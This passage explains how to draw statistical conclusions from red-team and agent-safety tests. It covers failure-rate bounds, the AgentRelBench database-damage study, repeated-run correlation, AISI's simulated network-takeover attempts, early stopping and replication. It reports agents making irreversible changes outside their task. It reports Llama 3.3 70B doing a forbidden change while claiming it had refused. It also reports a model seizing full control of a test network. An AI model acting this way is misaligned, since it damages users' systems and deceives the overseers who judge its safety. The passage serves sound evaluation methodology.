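If none of 40 runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%, the same as for a mail guard that lets none of 40 attacks through. The shortcut 3/n gives 7.5%. Zhang's 12 safe runs would leave a bound of 22% even if they were fully independent.

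A clean result can be strong evidence if the failure being tested for is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a test of 520 prompts. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If all 520 answers are harmless, the odds in favor of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

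Kaur argues that for very rare failures, making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones is more useful than making it longer. In an illustrative example, an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. With a fixed set of prompts and candidate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as far. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety, even if its success rate is high. In practice, nobody knows these two rates for a new attack until someone has tried it on models of known safety.

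### The AgentRelBench study

Khurdi's test suite, AgentRelBench, contains 20 tasks in customer service and IT administration. The software loads a fresh copy of the database before each run. Afterwards it compares the database with the original and counts any irreversible change outside the agent's task as damage. No language model takes part in the scoring. The study consisted of 2,128 runs on nine models. Khurdi used four of the models for development and held out three for the registered test. The plan classed the other two, both from Anthropic, as exploratory.

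No model damaged the database in every run of any task. The held-out models produced 42 damaging runs, spread over five combinations of model and task:

| Held-out model and task | Runs with damage | Chance that a single run looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, linking service agreements | 12 of 16 | 25.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B, reassigning cases | 10 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B, waiting for the review board | 4 of 16 | 75.0% |
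| gpt-oss-120b, waiting for the review board | 12 of 32 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, waiting for the review board | 4 of 32 | 87.5% |

Because the failures did not occur on every run, a single run of one of these five combinations would have missed the problem 57.5% of the time on average. On the development models, which had 13 such combinations, the miss rate was 80%.

Neither figure is a firm estimate for agents in general. The 80% is development evidence, since Khurdi had calibrated the tasks on the same models, and some records of those runs are incomplete. The 57.5% comes from models that had not been run on the tasks before, but the plan required at least eight damaging combinations and these models produced only five. Khurdi therefore reports this result as underpowered. Adding weaker models, which do damage on more tasks, could have brought the number to eight, but Khurdi chose not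 to add them after seeing the results.

Both figures probably understate how often a single run misses a dangerous combination, because they include only combinations in which at least one run did damage. A combination in which the agent does damage in 2% of runs has about an 85% chance (0.98^8) of showing none in eight runs, and would then be left out of the average.

The finding that no task always fails is also narrower than the preprint's title. One clean run proves that a combination does not fail every time, so the finding is certain for the five combinations in the table. But zero out of five is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 45% of all damaging combinations failing every time. Khurdi had also written the tasks to cause damage some of the time, because tasks that always or never failed could not have been used to answer the question.

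The registered rules led Khurdi to demote a finding initially intended as the main result. In 12 of 16 development runs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A judge who read only the transcripts would have scored those runs as safe. The plan required demoting the claim if held-out models did not behave the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did damage in 12 runs and never claimed to have refused, and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have refused in one of its four damaging runs. Khurdi now describes the behavior as specific to the Llama family.

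The plan had flaws that became visible only once there were results. It required a "pooled" miss rate above 50% over the damaging combinations, but didn't give the formula. The rate is 57.5%, which passes, if each combination counts equally, but 49.4%, which fails, if combinations are weighted by their number of damaging runs. Khurdi uses the first reading but discloses the second. Including the formula in the plan, or a script that computed the rate from dummy data, would have settled which reading applied before there were results.

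Khurdi also broke a rule about software errors. Under the plan, any combination in which more than 20% of runs ended in an error was invalid and had to be rerun. Two held-out combinations exceeded this limit, and Khurdi kept both. One was Mistral's case reassignment, where 9 of 16 runs had errors, though the agent had already done damage in all nine. Excluding it would have raised the miss rate to 62.5%, so keeping it weakened the headline result. The other combination involved no damage and does not affect the rate. This makes the departure less suspicious, but rerunning both combinations as planned would have been better than keeping or excluding them.

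### What 400 runs are worth

The formulas for k runs assume the runs are independent, but runs of the same task usually resemble each other because some tasks are easy for an attacker and others are hard. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks have the same failure rate and 1 if every task either always fails or never does.

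With m runs per task, the variance of the average result is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the mail guard's developer runs 40 scenarios ten times each and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so her 400 runs carry about as much information as 400 / 2.8 ≈ 143 independent runs. If she treated all 400 as independent, her confidence intervals would be too narrow by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7.

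Each additional repetition helps less. With 100 runs per scenario, she would have 4,000 runs worth about 192 independent ones, and no number of repetitions could take her past 40 / 0.2 = 200. If she ran 400 different scenarios once each, she would have 400 independent results from only 400 runs. But writing 360 more scenarios takes far more work, so people prefer to repeat the old ones.

The loss of effective sample size can be large in real studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), on when language models mention people by name, collected 2,400 responses to 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's stored notes, ran each of 36 facts ten times and had a correlation of only 0.077. Correcting for that correlation still made one barely significant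 difference non-significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, the study would have needed 164 runs per group instead of 97.

Repeated verdicts from a model judge can add almost no information, because a judge that misclassifies an answer once will probably do so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

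Most of the 10,200 rows audited in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* are identical replays. For such replays, ρ reaches its maximum of 1, so 400 runs of 40 scenarios have an effective sample size of 40.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical replays. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 programming tasks ten times under each of 12 configurations. Even at temperature zero, the share of tasks one agent solved varied from 18.2% to 21.4% between runs. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers or groups requests can change one word, and the agent may then follow a different plan. Testers should therefore compare the stored outputs before deciding whether repeated runs add new information.

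Across all configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points between single runs may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a small p-value does not make a comparison of two single runs reliable. This is slightly too strong for the mail guard, whose paired test accounts for chance in each scenario separately, but not for anything that all runs in one condition share, such as an overloaded server while the developer tested with the guard on.

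Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which adding more tasks cannot do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. For security, the 52.9% figure corresponds to an attacker who can try five times. CAISI also measured the advantage of repeated attempts in its hijacking exercise.

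Whether clustering matters depends on the claim. If the developer only wants to know how the agent behaves on these 40 scenarios, each repetition counts as a separate observation, because she isn't generalizing to others. Clustering can help when every condition covers the same tasks, since differences in task difficulty cancel when the conditions are compared. *Who Gets Named* relies on this to compare models that all answered the same prompts.

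The same reasoning applies to collections of scenarios and to models. If the 40 scenarios come from four collections, those within each collection may share a style, and four is a small number for judging how collections differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are so few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to measure the correlation well. Likewise, 400 runs on one model provide only one observation about how models differ, however varied the scenarios are.

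### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Some runs cost so much that even a well-funded tester does only a few. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and it estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

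A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of the same model. The observed success rate doubled, but the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits two small unpaired groups, gives p = 0.37. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second.

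With ten attempts each, the newer version would have needed nine completions to differ significantly from the older version's three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per version. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the two groups together would use up to 8.4 billion tokens.

AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which gives more information from each expensive attempt than a pass or fail result. On the first network, the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps and the next best model averaged 16.

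Ten attempts were also enough to support AISI's most important claim, that the model can take over such a network at all, because one completion proves it. The claim covers only networks like this one, without active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but this does not show that they were equally capable, since their true success rates could differ widely.

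### Stopping when the result looks good

When runs are expensive, testers are tempted to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. The mail guard's developer ruled this out in her plan because it raises the false-positive rate. Stopping early can also distort an estimated rate. Suppose an agent fails in 15.6% of runs, and a tester stops at the first failure and reports one failure divided by the number of runs. Her estimates will average 34%, more than twice the true rate.

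Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured the problem in a different kind of security test, which checks whether a chip's electromagnetic emissions reveal the data it is processing. They replaced the real data labels with random ones, so any alarm had to be false. Testing once at the end raised a false alarm in 0.0% to 4.7% of repetitions, compared with 2.7% to 12.9% when they tested repeatedly along the way.

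They also tried a method that lets the tester check the results as often as she likes, by treating the test as a series of bets against the assumption of no effect. The mail guard's developer could start with one dollar and bet half her money on each discordant pair. Her money grows by half if the attack succeeded only with the guard off, and shrinks by half if it succeeded only with the guard on. If the guard is useless, both outcomes are equally likely, so she gains nothing on average, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop and claim an effect whenever she reaches that amount.

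Eight favorable pairs in a row would bring her to $25.60. Ten favorable and two unfavorable pairs, the split in the development set, would leave her with $14.40, although the fixed test gave p = 0.039 for the same split. She would have reached $20 before the end only if the favorable pairs had come early.

This freedom requires more data when effects are weak. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many measurements as a test with a fixed end to reach an 80% detection rate. When the signal was strong, their method typically stopped after 2% to 8% of a 4,096-measurement budget. All their recordings came from one device, so the exact factors may not carry over. But the method seems well suited to agent tests in which each run is expensive and the tester expects a large effect. Waiting until the end is simpler for a test of 120 cheap runs.

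### Models that change between runs

Repeated runs measure the same thing only if the model stays the same. The two AISI results for Mythos Preview came from different versions with the same name, and Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public disagreement to this difference. Some people had seen benchmark results for an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while others were discussing a much stronger version from April.

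Singh and Srinivasa's agent used a local model labeled "gemma4:latest". Such a label does not identify a fixed set of weights, so they also checked the hash of the loaded model. With hosted models, the same request may go to different companies' servers, which can run compressed versions of the weights. Khurdi saw damage rates vary with the provider and the degree of compression but could not separate these from other causes. For the held-out models, Khurdi fixed one provider per model and switched off automatic rerouting.

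Fixing the provider takes almost no effort, but the result then applies only to that provider's version. Running the conditions in random order is also easy, and it makes gradual changes affect both conditions about equally. If the developer ran all guard-off scenarios on Monday and all guard-on scenarios on Friday, she could not tell the guard's effect from that of an update on Wednesday. She could also check for changes by repeating a few guard-off scenarios at the end of the test, but this takes some extra runs, and so few would reveal only a large change.

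### Re-execution and replication

Other researchers can check a published result at several levels, and each level reveals different mistakes. The easiest check is to recompute the statistics from released data. Khurdi provides a single command that regenerates every number in the results. Recomputing finds errors in arithmetic but does not check the outcome of each run.

A more demanding check is to grade stored outputs again. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, another team's system that improves its own code and keeps the versions that score best. They registered their plan, then re-executed 1,929 archived evaluations six times each. This took about 69 hours of computing time. They made no calls to a language model because they reused the code the agents had already written.

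The best version and the ranking of the system's three variants stayed the same. The archived verdict differed from the new ones in 23 evaluations (1.2%). Seven differences came from a revised list of required tests, and nine from tests that needed the internet connection the researchers had switched off. They could not explain the other seven, which disappeared on a second computer. Rebuilding the software environments from newer versions changed 16 verdicts.

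Few verdicts changed, but this is little evidence that rankings would hold when versions score closely. The best version had led the runner-up by 13 tasks out of about 200, so a handful of changed verdicts could not have altered the ranking. Re-execution also does not test whether the agents would write equally good code if they ran again.

Ding and colleagues' other study shows how easily a re-execution can include cases that test nothing. It tested whether grading without internet access rejects correct solutions. None of the 281 solutions they could evaluate was rejected, which would suggest a rate below about 1.1%. But the restriction made no difference to the grading conditions for 222 of them, and the remaining 59 give an upper bound of 4.95%. Those 59 came from only 25 tasks, and counting by task raises the bound to 11.3%. Ruling out a rejection rate of 3% would have required 99 independent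 solutions that the restriction could affect.

Testing whether an agent's behavior is stable requires running the agent again. The resources required vary widely. Han's runs with server settings cost less than a cent each, while Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 coding runs used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 430,000 per run. New runs don't correct faults in the original tasks or scoring rule.

The most informative check is for another team to write its own tasks, attacks and scoring program from the description of the claim. If the result still holds, it cannot depend on one team's wording, grader or unnoticed habits. The check mainly requires skilled labor, and the second team may get little credit for it. The original developers can reduce the work by releasing the frozen defense and stating exactly which attackers and settings their claim covers.

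A second team also needs enough cases to detect the claimed effect. Suppose the mail guard lowers attack success from 50% to 30%, as the 40 development scenarios suggested. Another team that ran 40 new scenarios would get a significant result only about 57% of the time. Readers might take a nonsignificant result to mean that the guard had failed, even if it works as claimed. With 120 scenarios, a guard this effective would rarely produce a nonsignificant result.
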